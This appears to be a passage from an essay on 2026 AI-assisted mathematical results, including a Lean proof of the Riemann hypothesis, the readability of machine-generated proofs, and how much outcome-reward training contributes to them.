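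A model's ideas also led to a readable paper in November. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had wanted for decades. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that the three credited its main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify it. They could hardly have simplified a method they didn't understand, so this is evidence that the model found a new strategy that humans can read.

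Some constructions are simple from the start. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a response to ten results that OpenAI announced in August, Yuen (2026) mentions "a simple, easy-to-describe non-sofic group". A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries, and a sofic group can be approximated by finite structures. Nobody had known whether a non-sofic group existed.

The research group Epoch AI found less originality when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Those tasks had no automatic checker. Parts of the proofs above also reuse old ideas, but in mathematics a new combination of old ideas can be enough to settle a famous problem. The proofs and Epoch AI's results may both reflect models that are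 much better at combining ideas than at judging which ideas matter.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, but few expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050 with AI assistance (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas nobody had linked before.

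Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains either. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checkers accept it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt to produce a readable version grew to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes*: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

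Reading the code would take about 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. But the number of lines is a poor guide to how many new ideas a proof contains, because formal proofs often have to include a lot of known mathematics. The Lean version of the Unique Games proof, for example, has 475 files and proves several older theorems from scratch.

Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians were still checking when Williams wrote. If the draft is correct, the theorem doesn't require millions of lines and has a proof short enough for people to read. That wouldn't make Claude's proof legible, since the two may use quite different ideas.

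For now, this is the strongest example of an AI result that people can use but not follow. It may not remain one, because the result was two weeks old at the start of December and mathematicians expect to spend months looking for the ideas in it. In a lecture McBurnett quotes, Tao says he wants the profession to put more effort into digesting proofs until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

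### Why a proof is a special case

Mathematics is an unusually favourable test of whether people can read a model's strategies. A Go program can play a strong move with no explanation, but each step of a proof must follow from definitions, assumptions or earlier steps, in a language that people designed. A strategy that the model couldn't express in this form would earn no reward and would never become a published theorem.

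This makes each step readable in principle, but the whole can still be hard to grasp. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, compares the problem to understanding software, the subject of his doctoral thesis. Someone can read every line of a large program without knowing what it is for or why it works. Similarly, a reader can follow each step of a proof without understanding the proof if it has too many steps and no visible plan.

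Even after a formal check, experts still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. This is much less work than reading the proof, and it is possible because the statement is short. Few tasks outside mathematics have such a short and complete definition of success.

Some mathematicians and philosophers think a correct result isn't enough, even in mathematics. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that mathematics is about understanding, and that people without it can't work out which answers they need. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would reserve the word "proof" for something intelligible that gives people insight, and say that AI has not produced one. Their objection partly applies to 17 million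 lines of code, but not to the unit distance proof, which people understood within days and used to solve another problem.

Finally, a proof shows why a theorem is true but not how the model found it. Someone can follow every step of the unit distance construction without learning why the model tried number fields of growing degree, or why it persisted. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, sees no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model searches inefficiently, but accepts that much of its thinking may happen outside the written steps. A readable proof could come from a judgement about what to try that nobody can describe, much like AlphaGo's judgement about move 37.

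### How much outcome training contributed

These results show what trained models can do, but premise 2 is about what outcome training adds. Testing it requires comparing the trained models with the same models before that training.

The developers have published little that would help determine how much outcome rewards contributed. OpenAI's announcement in May didn't describe how it trained the model. Describing a model as general-purpose doesn't rule out heavy training on mathematics with outcome rewards, alongside many other tasks. OpenAI also measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem when they use different amounts of computing to answer. The same measurement on the base model would be much better evidence of what the rewards added.

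Pretraining probably supplied much of what these proofs needed. The papers on towers of number fields had already been published, and Wood complains that the model's paper did not credit closely related ideas. A model trained on a wide range of work in both geometry and number theory can connect them more easily than specialists in only one field. It is unclear whether outcome training then only improved this ability or led the model to discover something new.

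Trying many problems also makes some successes more likely. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 open Erdős problems, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team solved nine of 353, or about 2.5%. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Famous successes chosen from long lists are weak evidence of how reliable a model is, or how rare its best answers are.

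In August, Claude used an organised search to raise the proven minimum share of zeta zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis to 67.2%. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of Claude to vet its approaches. Anthropic says the result was a by-product of a request to prove the hypothesis itself and extends mathematicians' earlier ideas.

Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, describes a similar arrangement in which instances of an unreleased Anthropic model looked for existing ideas, proposed and combined new ones, tested them and supervised each other. The result rules out a class of large quantum speedups, as Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had expected. Such proofs may be partly due to the surrounding software rather than to anything the model learned from rewards,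 just as much of AlphaGo's strength came from search.

OpenAI's model spent most of its effort trying to disprove Erdős's conjecture, which hints that outcome training matters. A model that only imitated mathematicians would probably have tried to prove the conjecture, because they believed it. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, had found that GPT-5.2 made little headway on a problem if they told it the problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. A model learns from human text which problems are considered hopeless, but an outcome reward reinforces any attempt that succeeds. If rewards mainly make a model more persistent and less deferential to expert opinion, they could produce results like OpenAI's without the model learning any new mathematical concepts. This explanation fits the comments about the model's patience, but nobody has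 tested it.

Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by counting the bits in the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. This measure could also help to assign credit. The hints for the unit distance problem might begin with "look for a counterexample" and later mention number fields of increasing degree. Without a hint of $k$ bits, the expert could still try all $2^k$ possibilities. Twenty bits would take about a million attempts, and 40 bits about a trillion.

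Researchers could give the same hints to a base model and its outcome-trained version, and measure how many bits of hints each needs to finish the proof. If the base model needed only a few more bits, the training would mostly have sharpened an existing ability. If it needed 40 more, it would practically never have found the proof by itself. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed fairly short hints for the unit distance problem, but a base model might need much longer ones.
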